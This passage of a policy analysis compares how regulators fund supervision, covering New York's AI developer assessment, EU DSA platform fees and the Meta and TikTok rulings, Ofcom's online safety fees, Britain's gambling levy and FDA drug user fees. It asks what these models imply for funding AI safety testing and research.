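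Under *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), a state tax on interstate business must also fall on an activity with a substantial connection to the state, be fairly apportioned, not discriminate against interstate commerce, and be fairly related to what the state provides. If courts applied this test to the assessment, the apportionment requirement would be the hardest to meet, because dividing the bill among developers by worldwide revenue would make each developer's payment depend mostly on sales unconnected to New York.

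The state could answer that it uses revenue only to divide a fixed cost, and that the cost arises from supervising these companies. This is a good answer, but it doesn't solve the problem of duplication. If every state opened a similar office, developers would pay fifty times for people to read much the same reports. The department could weaken the apportionment objection by dividing the cost according to each developer's revenue in New York, as it does with insurers' premiums. It would then have to decide how much of the revenue from a chatbot subscription, or from a model that a New York bank uses through a data centre in Virginia, counts as New York revenue.

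## Supervision fees on large online platforms in the European Union and Britain

New York's assessment does not begin until January 2027, but European regulators already charge online companies in a similar way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has billed the largest platforms and search engines for their supervision since 2023. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, sent its first online safety invoices in October 2026. Both divide a budget among the companies they oversee. The Commission's fees are based on number of users but capped at 0.05% of each company's worldwide profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing and the others cover its share. Ofcom's fees are based on revenue, regardless of profit.

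### What the EU fee pays for

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The companies behind these services must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to elections, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and pay the European Commission an annual supervisory fee (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

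The fees must cover the full estimated cost of that supervision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) lists what may go into the estimate, including staff and their overheads, studies, outside experts, and software designed to "analyse, supervise and test the functioning" of a service. That last item is much clearer than anything in New York's law, under which model testing is hard to justify. A legislature that wanted AI developers to pay for evaluations could copy that wording almost word for word.

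According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the work cost €42.6 million in 2025, several times CAISI's budget. Half of it paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff. Most of the rest went on computer systems and outside expertise, including €5 million for help from the EU's intellectual property office. The fee did not cover another €3.6 million of DSA work, such as supporting action against smaller platforms, which the Commission paid for from the general EU budget.

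Companies pay in advance. The Commission publishes its cost estimate for the next year by the end of June, sends each company a decision by the end of November and collects the money by 31 December. EU budget rules reserve this money for supervision. The €54.8 million that companies paid in 2025 therefore funded the Commission's work in 2026.

The Commission estimated that it would spend €58.2 million in 2025 but spent €15.7 million less, partly because its 80 new recruits arrived later than planned. It will subtract the surplus from its estimate for 2027. A new AI testing body would probably also underspend, since it can bill developers much faster than it can hire scientists.

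### How the Commission divides the cost

The calculation has four steps.

1. The Commission gives each service a coefficient based on its average monthly users in the EU. The coefficient is 1 for 45 to 55 million users and rises by 0.2 for every further 10 million.
2. It divides the estimated cost in proportion to the coefficients. A service that was subject to the rules for only part of the year counts for less.
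3. It caps each company's total at 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If the company belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the group's profit counts. A company that fails to hand over its accounts loses the benefit of the cap.
4. It spreads whatever the cap has removed over the companies still below their caps, again by coefficient. If that pushes another company over its cap, the Commission repeats the step.

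News reports often treat the cap on the fee as its rate. For example, Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) described the fee as equal to 0.05% of net income, but a profitable company can pay far less than that.

In the invented example below, supervision costs €10 million and three companies each run one service all year.

| Company | Monthly EU users | Coefficient | Worldwide profit | Cap | Share before the cap | Final fee |
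|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 2.0 | Loss of €5 billion | €0 | €4.0 million | €0 |
| B | 80 million | 1.6 | €10 billion | €5 million | €3.2 million | €5.0 million |
| C | 70 million | 1.4 | €20 billion | €10 million | €2.8 million | €5.0 million |

Company A has the most users but lost money, so its €4 million share is split between B and C in the ratio 1.6 to 1.4. That raises B's share to €5.33 million and C's to €4.67 million. B's share is now €0.33 million over its cap, and that excess moves to C. C has the fewest users but pays 79% more than its original share, because A lost money and B earned less than C.

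In comments on the draft rules, CCIA (2023), a technology trade association, argued that companies should not have to bear the amounts left over when others reach their caps. The objection is reasonable, since a company below its cap does nothing to make a capped company expensive to supervise. But the Commission wanted the fees to cover its whole cost, and taxpayers have to pay whatever the companies don't.

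### The Meta and TikTok cases

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in early 2024, mainly over how the Commission had counted users. Companies count their users in different ways, and some had claimed confidentiality for their figures, so the Commission estimated every company's user numbers with data from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It described this method in an annex to each company's fee decision.

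The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled both companies' fee decisions on 10 September 2025. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), however, it accepted that the Commission could use its own estimates. TikTok had argued that the Commission should have relied on the figures companies reported and asked them for more information where those fell short. The court found that nothing in the DSA rules out a common method. A company's fee depends on its size relative to the others, so using the same method for every company matters more than getting any one total exactly right. The Commission's rules also let it use reported figures, information it requests or "any other information available", without ranking them.

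TikTok won on the ground that the Commission had set its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal act. The DSA requires the Commission to set out the "detailed methodology" for the fees in a delegated act. This is a general rule on which the Commission must first consult national experts, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object to it before it takes effect. The Commission did adopt a delegated act in 2023, but on counting users it contained little more than a list of the three sources of data. The method itself appeared only in the fee decisions, which are implementing acts and not subject to that scrutiny.

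The Commission answered that a detailed method would need updating every year and might expose business secrets. The court was not persuaded, noting that the annex contained no secrets. The number of users was an essential part of the fee, so the method for counting them belonged in the delegated act.

Because the judges annulled the decisions on that ground, they did not rule on TikTok's other arguments, which included objections to the profit cap, to how the Commission redistributes the amounts the cap removes, and to the staff costs it counts. Whether the Commission can legally make some companies pay for others is therefore still undecided.

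Neither company got its money back. The judges had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and they feared that refunding these companies and others with similar claims would leave the Commission unable to supervise anyone. They kept the fee decisions in effect until the Commission replaces them, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final.

That period has not started, because the Commission appealed. It filed its appeal in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported in January that the Commission had appealed both judgments. The appeals were still pending in June 2026, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it upholds the judgments, the Commission will have to adopt a new counting rule and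 recalculate the 2023 fees, and the General Court warned that the 2024 fees could be affected too. If it overturns them, a court will still have to rule on the objections to the cap.

The number of cases has grown. The Commission's report lists 11 pending in March 2026, two over the 2023 fees, three over the 2024 fees and six over the 2025 fees. Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando had joined Meta and TikTok in challenging the fees. Payers can challenge each new fee decision, as they can the FCC's quarterly rate. But all of them paid their 2025 fees on time.

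The General Court's objection resembles the Fifth Circuit's objection to USAC. Neither court rejected the duty to pay. The General Court found that the legislature had not authorised the legal instrument the agency used, and the Fifth Circuit found that Congress had not authorised the agency's use of a private company. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the rate, but the General Court kept the fee in force. An AI levy could avoid the European mistake if its statute, or a formal rule made under it, specified how to measure each developer's share. Computing power and AI revenue, however, are at least as hard to measure consistently as user numbers.

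### ChatGPT and the AI Act

The DSA fee will soon apply to an AI developer, OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The extra duties start four months after notification, around the end of the year. Because the fee depends on the number of days a service is covered, OpenAI's first substantial bill would come in late 2027.

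If the coefficients continue to rise at the same rate, ChatGPT's would be 3.2, compared with 7.2 for Google Search, which has 364 million users. Before the cap, OpenAI would owe a little under half of what Google owes for its search engine. But the cap for 2027 will depend on profits in the previous financial year. If OpenAI made a loss that year, it would pay nothing. Profitable companies would then pay for the supervision of ChatGPT, including Google, which sells a competing chatbot.

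The fee would also pay for a different kind of scrutiny from the tests AISI and CAISI run. The DSA covers a service's effects on its users and on public life, including minors, elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million are users of ChatGPT's search function, and that it is unclear how far the rules apply to the rest of the chatbot. They argue that the Commission could still examine how the underlying model is designed and used, since that affects the information people receive.

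User numbers suit a law about the spread of harmful content, since a platform with more users can spread more of it, but they are a poor measure of how much testing a frontier model needs. A model that a few thousand engineers use to find security flaws may need far more testing than a popular chatbot, yet its developer would pay no fee under the DSA.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act as adopted has no equivalent of the DSA's fee, so the Commission can't charge these developers for the cost of supervising them. Fines can't replace a fee, because they depend on someone breaking the rules and no one can budget for them. After the General Court's ruling, the Commission could hardly create a fee on its own initiative, so it would need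 new legislation.

The DSA's fee is unusual even among the EU's technology laws. PYMNTS reported in *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* that the Commission did not intend to charge for enforcing that act, which regulates how the largest technology companies treat competitors.

### Ofcom's online safety fees

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users, especially children, from illegal and harmful content. Ofcom enforces it and recovers the cost through fees on the larger companies. The fees must cover Ofcom's costs without exceeding them, and any surplus or shortfall carries over to the next year.

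Ofcom bases its fees on qualifying worldwide revenue, which is a company's worldwide earnings from the parts of its services where people may encounter other users' posts, search results or pornography. According to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), updated on 4 December 2026, a company is liable if this revenue reaches £250 million a year, unless its revenue from British users is below £10 million. Ofcom divides its costs by the total qualifying worldwide revenue of all liable companies and charges each company the resulting percentage of its own.

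The thresholds reflect a judgment about which companies can bear the burden. According to CMS's *Online Safety Act*, Ofcom had considered any threshold from £200 million to £500 million appropriate. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, accepted its recommendation of £250 million. Kendall (2025) wrote to Ofcom in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* that this would spare small services and that the £10 million exemption would encourage foreign companies to enter the British market. She intends to review the threshold after the first year and asked Ofcom to prioritise work on possible exemptions for lower-risk sectors, such as specialised search services.

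If Ofcom had to recover £80 million from liable companies with a combined £400 billion in qualifying revenue (both figures are invented), the rate would be 0.02%. A company with £1 billion in qualifying revenue would pay £200,000 and one with £250 million would pay £50,000, but one with £249 million would pay nothing.

Charging on worldwide revenue produces odder results for companies that do little business in Britain. A company with £20 billion of qualifying revenue, only £10 million of it from British users, would owe £4 million at the same rate, or 40% of its British revenue. If it earned slightly less in Britain, it would owe nothing. The FCC's rules produce a similar result for companies that mostly sell international calls, and New York may face the same problem if it splits its bill according to worldwide revenue.

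More than 40 companies notified Ofcom for 2026/27, the first charging year, in which fees are based on 2024 revenue. Ofcom invoiced the liable companies in October 2026 and gave them 30 days to pay, with instalments for the largest bills. The next invoices are due from April 2027.

The fee rules leave companies the most room to argue about which revenue counts. If only part of a service is regulated, the company must divide its revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis. Ofcom counts at least some of the revenue if the company would not have earned it without the regulated part. It found that some companies had left out evidence or explanations requested in its guidance, and it used its legal powers to demand more.

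That test would be hard to apply to an AI subscription that covers web search, coding and image generation for one monthly price. If only search is regulated, the developer will want to assign most of the price to the other features, much as American mobile companies gain by assigning revenue to data instead of calls. Ofcom can check such allocations more easily than USAC, though, because it has a few dozen payers to examine and USAC has more than 3,000.

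### The problem with capping fees by profit

Unlike the Commission, Ofcom would charge a loss-making company with enough revenue. The Commission justifies its cap by arguing that a fee should not exceed a company's economic capacity, which makes sense for some services. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, is on the list of designated companies, and it would be strange to bill it like Google just because their audiences are similar.

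The argument is much weaker for frontier developers. Many lose money because they choose to spend more on training new models than they earn. Investors cover the difference, and a company that can raise billions for data centres can afford a few million for testing.

A cap based on profit also falls as a developer spends more on building powerful models, which is what creates the need for testing. A developer with €20 billion in revenue that spends €8 billion on running its services and €15 billion on training new models loses €3 billion, so its cap is zero. If it spent only €5 billion on training, it would make €7 billion and could owe up to €3.5 million. No developer would spend an extra €10 billion to avoid a €3.5 million fee, so the cap is unlikely to change how much developers spend on training, but it would change who pays for the testing.

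Under the DSA the damage is limited, because the payers include Google, Meta and Amazon, whose profits come mostly from other businesses. An AI levy would have far fewer payers. Raising AISI's £66 million a year under a cap of 0.05% of profit would require combined profits of £132 billion. Independent laboratories that lose money would pay nothing, so the whole cost would fall on the few developers that belong to profitable groups. If those groups earned less than £132 billion between them, the testing body would be short of money. The DSA's rule for redistributing the cost would not help, because every payer would already be at the cap.

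A legislature could tie the cap to revenue or to spending on AI development, which would keep the protection without exempting the biggest spenders. It could also set a minimum fee for any company above a certain size, so that a loss-making laboratory would pay something for the tests of its own models. Non-profit services could have a separate exemption, as universities do under New York's law.

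## Britain's gambling levy and research on the industry's harms

Britain's gambling levy is the closest existing parallel to a safety research levy on AI developers. A fifth of it pays for research on the harm that gambling does, and the rest pays for treating and preventing that harm, whereas Ofcom's fees pay officials to supervise companies. Until 2025, gambling companies chose how much to give for this work and who received it. The law now sets the amount and public bodies spend it, but the companies still hold the records of how their customers gamble, which many researchers need.

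### Donations chosen by the payers

Under the old system, the Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling in Great Britain, required every operator to give money each year to at least one organisation working on research, education or treatment. Operators chose the organisation and the amount, so a token sum could satisfy the rule. Most of the money went through GambleAware, a charity that took full control of distributing it in 2017, according to SBC News (2026).

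All such funding came to only about £6 million a year around 2013, according to LabourList's opinion article *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026). Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review* reports that the industry later gave 0.1% of its profits through GambleAware, while the largest operators gave another 1% of their gross gambling yield through a separate arrangement. No law set either percentage. Gross gambling yield is what an operator keeps after paying out winnings, before paying staff, rent or taxes.

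Critics say this arrangement shaped what researchers studied. Studies of which people are prone to addiction lead to advice for those people, while studies of which games are most addictive lead to limits on the games. A funder that prefers the first kind can pay for more of them without altering any results. In Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025), the anthropologist Rebecca Cassidy said that work on "problem gamblers" and "responsible gambling" had framed the issue in the industry's favour. Will Prochaska, who runs a campaign against gambling advertising, said the industry had always been comfortable with studies of individuals' weaknesses.

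Both were arguing from experience, and neither compared the findings of industry-funded studies with those of independent ones. Such a comparison would be difficult, because one charity that depended on the industry's donations had funded nearly the whole field. John McAlaney, a psychologist who opposes a ban on researchers who took GambleAware's money, told the same publication that he could hardly think of a gambling researcher who hadn't. His remark is the best evidence of the risk because he was defending those researchers. He added that good behavioural psychologists avoided the subject for fear of damaging their reputations, so the old system probably also kept out people who might have asked different questions.

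### What the law changed

Section 123 of the Gambling Act 2005 lets ministers impose a levy. They used this power 20 years later, in *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025*, which took effect on 6 April 2025. The government's guidance page, *Statutory gambling levy*, lists the rates.

| Type of operator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos, betting shops | 0.5% |
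| Racecourse bookmakers, adult gaming centres, bingo halls | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, gambling machine businesses, charity and local lotteries | 0.1% |

Most operators pay a percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield. If customers stake £100 million with an online casino and win back £96 million, the yield is £4 million and the levy is £44,000, whether or not the casino made a profit. Lotteries pay a percentage of what they keep after prizes and contributions to good causes, and the National Lottery is exempt.

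The Gambling Commission sends its invoices on 1 September and operators must pay in full before 1 October. An operator that pays late can lose its licence, according to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025). The risk of losing a licence makes the levy easy to enforce, but this enforcement depends on a licensing system that Britain does not have for AI developers.

Half of the money goes to treatment, through NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments. Prevention gets 30%, which in England goes to the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department. The remaining 20% is for research and goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, apart from a small portion that the Gambling Commission uses for its own research. The Act also requires ministers and the Treasury to consent to the spending.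 Operators took part in the public consultation on the levy, but they do not negotiate over what it funds, whereas drug companies negotiate with the US drug regulator over what their fees fund.

Unlike the charges set by the FCC, New York, the European Commission and Ofcom, the levy has fixed rates. If an operator leaves the market, the others do not pay more, and the public bodies have to adjust their spending.

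### How much the levy raised

In December 2025 the government told Parliament that the levy had raised just under £120 million, "subject to final checks" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The final figure was probably about £111 million. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which directs the levy, recorded just over £239 million of levy income in its 2025–26 accounts. That income covered two levy years and included £128 million that the Gambling Commission had not yet invoiced, which leaves £111 million for the first year. UKRI and the Gambling Commission put the 20% research share for 2025–26 at £22.1 million, which implies a similar total of £110.5 million.

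Refunds probably explain most of the missing £9 million. In September 2025 the Gambling Commission invoiced operators for their revenue from customers abroad as well as in Great Britain. It later decided that the regulations cover only gambling by people physically in Great Britain, cancelled the foreign invoices and promised refunds by the end of February 2026. New York has not yet decided the equivalent question of whether a developer's share should reflect its revenue in the state or worldwide.

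Even after the refunds, the levy raised more than the government's forecast of £90 million to £100 million, and the second year's £128 million is about 15% higher than the first year's total. The growth rate is approximate because most operators' first-year bills were scaled up from nine months of data. The levy's income could still fall if ministers follow the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026), which calls for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising and expects one to make the industry smaller. That loss of income would be fairly harmless, because fewer people would need treatment. AI developers' revenue has no such link to risk, since a price war could halve it while their models became more dangerous.

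### Where the research money went

UKRI is an arm's-length body. Ministers decide how much it gets for gambling research, but UKRI writes the calls for proposals, and independent researchers review the applications. Operators have no part in either step.

The largest award so far funds a national research centre that opened on 14 May 2026, led by Heather Wardle of the University of Glasgow in partnership with three other universities. By then UKRI had also funded 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships and four policy fellows, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* (2026). The partnerships begin with a planning year. One received £150,000 to prepare a bid for a £5 million, four-year project, according to the University of St Andrews' *Funding awarded for new national research programme on gambling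 harms*. The full projects are due to start in September 2027.

UKRI's call for the centre allowed a total cost of up to £10 million, and each rapid review could cost up to £50,000. If every partnership received £150,000, the awards up to May, excluding the fellowships, total at most about £14 million. That is well below the £22.1 million available for the first year alone, and some of it will be spent over several years. UKRI's £18 million call, *Gambling harms research grants*, offers up to £2 million a project and should use up much of the difference, but it does not close until 8 December 2026. UKRI has also offered up to £1 million a project for work on the links between gambling and video games, in *Video games and gambling-related harms*.

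Treatment and prevention were slow to start too. The Gambling Commission pays the public bodies only after they confirm what they have spent. By the end of March 2026 it had paid out £24 million across all three purposes and held £90 million in cash. The European Commission also underspent its platform fees. A levy for AI safety research would need a rule that lets unspent money carry over, or funders would rush to award grants before each of the first years ended.

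### Who may take the money

UKRI tries to keep gambling operators that pay the levy out of levy-funded research. It bars them from hosting or receiving awards and restricts their co-funding of projects. It also expects researchers not to take money from them while holding a levy grant. UKRI's declaration form covers researchers' shares, consultancies and memberships in the gambling sector, and the interests of their spouses and close family (UKRI, 2026).

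UKRI's first call for the centre, in June 2025, required partnerships with outside organisations and named "industry" among them. Campaigners and academics objected, and UKRI revised the details seven times in eight weeks. It said that "industry" meant businesses of any kind, and that it would allow contact with gambling companies only in limited cases. Prochaska welcomed the change but said the research themes "could have been written by the gambling industry". Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have conflict* reported that a group of public health researchers had warned that weak rules on conflicts of interest would lead to more harm.

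The complaint about the rules was justified, but the one about the themes seems overstated. The themes include individual risk factors such as mental health and trauma, but also operators' practices, product design and targeted advertising, which critics said the old system neglected.

Academics disagreed about how to treat researchers' past industry funding. Cassidy said that researchers who had taken an industry's money should generally wait five years before joining a programme like this one, and other academics wanted at least three. McAlaney replied that such a ban would exclude nearly all established gambling researchers. UKRI did not impose a waiting period and relied instead on peer review and its own checks for undue influence. A waiting period works in a field where most researchers never took industry money, but in gambling research it would have left few experienced people to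 lead the new centre or review its applications. UKRI could have compromised by applying the waiting period only to reviewers and advisers, who influence many projects at once. The administrators of a levy for AI safety research would face the same choice, since some of the field's researchers have worked for developers or held grants from the voluntary safety funds that developers support.

### Distance from government

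An arm's-length body can also protect research from ministers, who have interests of their own. The government aims both to reduce gambling harm and to grow the industry. The Lords committee examined these aims and found that the government's reluctance to curb advertising limited its ability to reduce harm. A research council can stop ministers from choosing studies that suit them, but ministers can still decline to act on the findings.

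In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government kept the industry from influencing levy-funded work. The gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, replied that the bodies spending the money had set their own conflict-of-interest policies. This leaves the decisions with specialists, but a charity or researcher may face different rules depending on which body funds them. A programme board also oversees the levy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). DCMS promised an annual report on the spending, which another minister expected in summer 2026, as Parallel Parliament records, but it does not appear to have been published by early December.

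Gambling research is further protected because UKRI answers to the science and technology department, DSIT, while a different department, DCMS, is responsible for the gambling industry. An AI levy paid through UKRI would lack this separation, because DSIT also promotes the AI industry and runs AISI. Parliament could compensate by writing the research share into law, so that ministers could not cut it after an unwelcome finding. A fixed share gives researchers a reason to enter a neglected field and stay there, but it also means that gambling research gets its 20% even in a year when treatment needs the money more.

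### The handover from GambleAware

Operators' duty to donate ended on 31 March 2025, and GambleAware closed a year later. Charities were due to move from GambleAware's grants to levy money in April 2026, but the public bodies were not ready. DCMS set up a three-month emergency fund because it feared that services for vulnerable people would lose funding, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). Only charities that had depended on the old system and failed to win levy grants could apply. The deadline was 30 April, a month after their previous funding could have run out.

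In its closing letter to MPs, GambleAware warned of delayed decisions, a fragmented system and missing clinical coordination (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware*, 2026). GambleAware was losing its role and had reason to be critical, but the emergency fund supports its complaint about delay. *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations* (Evans, 2026) shows that part of the new system was still provisional in November, more than seven months after the charity closed.

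The levy started before the public bodies had finished designing their programmes, and ministers had a year in which they could run the old and new systems together. If an AI levy replaced existing safety grants, the government could avoid the same gap by keeping the old funders running until the new ones made their first awards.

### What operators objected to

Independent bookmakers complained most about the cost. The government first proposed charging betting shops 0.4% of yield and exempting the first £500,000, but the final rules set the rate at 0.5% and waive only bills of £10 or less, according to the Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators*. A bookmaker with a yield of £400,000 would have paid nothing under the proposal and now owes £2,000. If it makes £5 of profit on every £100 of yield, the levy takes a tenth of its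 profit.

The 1.1% rate changed much less for the largest online operators, which had already been giving about 1% of their yield, though they could no longer choose who received the money. The reform was therefore hardest on the companies with the least influence under the old system. The government replied that lower rates for some sectors kept the burden proportionate, but the independents pointed out that arcades would pay less than they would.

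The industry also argues that higher costs and tighter rules drive customers to illegal gambling sites, which pay no levy and offer no protection. Operators have made this argument mainly about taxes and advertising. In April 2026 a group of MPs and peers replied that the industry relied on outdated research and ignored countries where operators had absorbed tax rises and stayed in business, according to SBC News (2026). The group also argued that heavy promotion by licensed companies harms more people, some of whom then bar themselves from licensed sites and have only illegal ones left. Even if higher taxes do drive customers to illegal sites, the levy probably moves very few, because a charge of at most 1.1% of yield is too small to worsen the odds noticeably.

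### When the payers hold the evidence

The gambling levy effectively separates the operators that pay it from the bodies that spend the money. An operator can no longer stop paying because it dislikes a study, and it takes no part in deciding grants. But operators record every bet their online customers make, and in 2025 a committee of MPs wrote to the government about the "asymmetry in access to this information" (SBC News, 2025). A company can compare how much the same people lose on a faster and a slower game, while outside researchers mostly have to rely on surveys, bank records and studies of people who seek treatment.

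UKRI's rules let researchers deal with a gambling company to obtain its data if UKRI approves in advance, the company neither funds nor co-writes the work, and the researchers declare the contact. Researchers who already have a company's agreement to share data must attach a letter of support from the company, but the rules don't require any operator to write one. An operator can help a researcher who studies treatment and ignore one who studies product design, without making any payment that a conflict-of-interest form would record.

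AI safety research depends even more on the companies that would pay the levy. Researchers can experiment on models whose weights are public and pay to query commercial ones. But they need the developer's permission to test whether an unreleased model hides its abilities, or to examine the inner workings of a company's strongest model. Under a levy, developers would no longer control the grants, but they would still control access to their models, and early access can be worth more to a researcher's career than a grant.

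A law could deal with this by requiring developers to give researchers access as well as pay the levy. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to give researchers data. An AI law could require developers to open their models to projects approved by a research council, which would then both choose and fund the researchers. Developers would have fair objections about trade secrets and theft, but a public testing body could address some of them by hosting the work on secure computers.

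The law would also have to settle who may delay or block publication. UKRI's conditions for industry contact require safeguards against undue influence but do not mention a veto over publication. A developer might have a good reason to withhold details of a dangerous weakness, but it could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing one, so someone else would need to decide.

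## Drug companies' fees and the US Food and Drug Administration

American drug companies have far more say over their fees than British gambling operators have over their levy, because they renegotiate the terms every five years with their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medicines. It charges them fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) and in return promises to review their applications by set deadlines. The fees now cover 77% of the cost of the reviews. Reviews have become much faster since 1992, but researchers disagree about whether the deadlines have made drugs less safe, and critics object that the companies help to set the agency's goals.

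### What companies pay

A company owes an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the fee is $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data (results from trials in people) and half that if it doesn't, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The company also owes a programme fee of $416,857 a year for each approved product. Different strengths of a drug can count as separate products, up to five per application, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026). A company with three such products and one new application that needs clinical data would pay about $5.85 million for the year.

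The FDA sets its fees to meet a revenue target, which the law defines as the previous year's base plus adjustments for inflation, workload and other costs. It aims to raise 80% of the target from programme fees and 20% from application fees, and calculates each fee by dividing its share of the target by the number of payments expected.

In fiscal 2025 the FDA spent $1.759 billion on reviewing drugs, of which $1.360 billion came from fees and $399 million from appropriations, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The money paid for 5,153 staff-years. Fees covered 74% of the cost in 2021.

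The FDA says that these payments, though called user fees, "are not a fee for service". It pools them and can spend them on any part of drug review, including factory inspections, guidance for companies and research related to reviews. A company whose drugs have been on the market for years therefore helps to pay for the review of a competitor's new drug. The application fee resembles an ordinary user fee, but the programme fee, which raises about four times as much, is more like a levy on companies with drugs on the market.

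Many applicants pay nothing. In fiscal 2025, the FDA received 68 applications subject to fees and about 51 exempt ones, counting each half-fee application as half. Most of the exempt applications were for rare diseases, and others came from small companies making their first application.

### Rules that keep taxpayers' money in the system

Congress might cut the FDA's taxpayer funding as fees rise, so the law lets the FDA collect and spend the fees only if three conditions hold each year. The FDA's overall appropriation for salaries and expenses must be at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also spend at least as much taxpayer money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. Finally, Congress must specify the amount of fees in that year's budget law, so unlike the universal service fund's money, the fees need a yearly vote.

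These rules, called triggers, are a serious deterrent because falling below either minimum would endanger more than $1 billion in fees. But both minimums are low. In fiscal 2025 the first was $1.59 billion, and Congress had appropriated $3.52 billion. The second was $288 million, so the FDA could have cut taxpayer spending on drug review by $111 million, or 28%, and still kept its fees.

The minimums rise only with inflation, while spending on drug review has grown much faster, so the second minimum now guarantees that taxpayers will cover only about 16% of the cost of review. The triggers have stopped Congress from withdrawing its money, but they have not stopped the FDA from becoming dependent on fees. A minimum public share of the budget, such as a third, would protect an AI testing body from that dependence better than a minimum sum would.

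### Faster reviews

Companies pay the fees partly to get faster decisions. In the law's early years, the FDA committed to deciding 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications, for drugs that offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, within six months. The goal for ordinary applications became ten months in 1997.

The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives the current median time to approval as 12 months for ordinary drugs and eight for priority ones. It also reports that 70% of new medicines reached patients abroad first in 1992, while about 70% are now approved first in the United States.

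The Chamber speaks for businesses that want the fees renewed, but nobody seriously disputes that the wait got shorter. The cause is less clear, because the fees brought new staff and deadlines at the same time. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Either the extra reviewers or the deadlines could have shortened the wait, and comparing the years before and after 1992 can't separate their effects.

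### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later needed a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

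The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. But only 88 of the study's 314 drugs fell into that group, so the two sides evidently counted differently.

In July Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near deadlines and 5% of the 226 others, so the risk was about three times as high rather than nearly five times. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could change the result considerably.

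In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first tested whether deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. For 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance in each month of a review that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Nothing similar happened before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

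They then looked at what happened to 337 of the drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. These estimates adjust for the disease, the novelty of the treatment, its priority status and the company's experience. One possible reason is that reviewers run out of time to settle a drug's label and plans for managing its risks.

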